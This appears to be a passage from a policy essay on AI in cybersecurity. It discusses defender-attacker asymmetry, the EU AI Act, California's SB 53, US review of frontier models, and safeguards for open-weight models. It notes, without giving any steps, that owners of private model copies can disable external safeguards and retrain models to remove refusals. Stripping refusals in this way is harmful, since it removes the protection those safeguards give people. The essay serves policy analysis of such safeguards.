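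The critic probably has the better case for the next few years. An attacker can run an agent freely and accept that it often fails, whereas a defender's agent may shut down something important by mistake. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Cheaper inference doesn't solve that problem. It helps defenders most with low-risk work, such as searching their own code for flaws before anyone else does, where they gain as much as attackers from the formula for repeated attempts.

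### Rules on deployment and release

Existing laws put most duties on developers, before or at release. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Organisations that use AI in high-risk areas also have duties, such as keeping logs and ensuring human oversight. These do not apply to someone running a model at home for private purposes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

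California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties address the risk of theft but do very little once weights are stolen, because a developer can't report misuse on machines it can't monitor.

US federal policy has a wider gap. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web says it reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Open models are likely to gain the same abilities some months after closed ones, so reviewing closed models delays the spread of those abilities. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix their systems, but AISI warns that they have less time as the lag between closed and open models shrinks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance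 from just four months ago*.

Proposals differ on what should happen before release. Papadatos argues that companies shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities at all. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defences that at least some leading developers already use. The standard could strengthen safeguards on the least protected hosted models, but a user with a private copy can switch off any safeguard that runs outside the model and retrain the model to remove the rest. Developers and governments therefore have little control over an open model once it is released.

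Hardware with permanently fixed weights could give regulators another point of control. A company that builds chips like Taalas's HC1 has to choose a model before ordering the chips from a factory, and the owner can't replace that model later. Regulators could require the manufacturer to test it as they would a hosted model. To keep owners from training away the model's refusals, the manufacturer would also have to leave out support for adapters or restrict which ones the chip accepts. Without adapter support, a flaw found after sale would stay in every chip until its owner threw it away.
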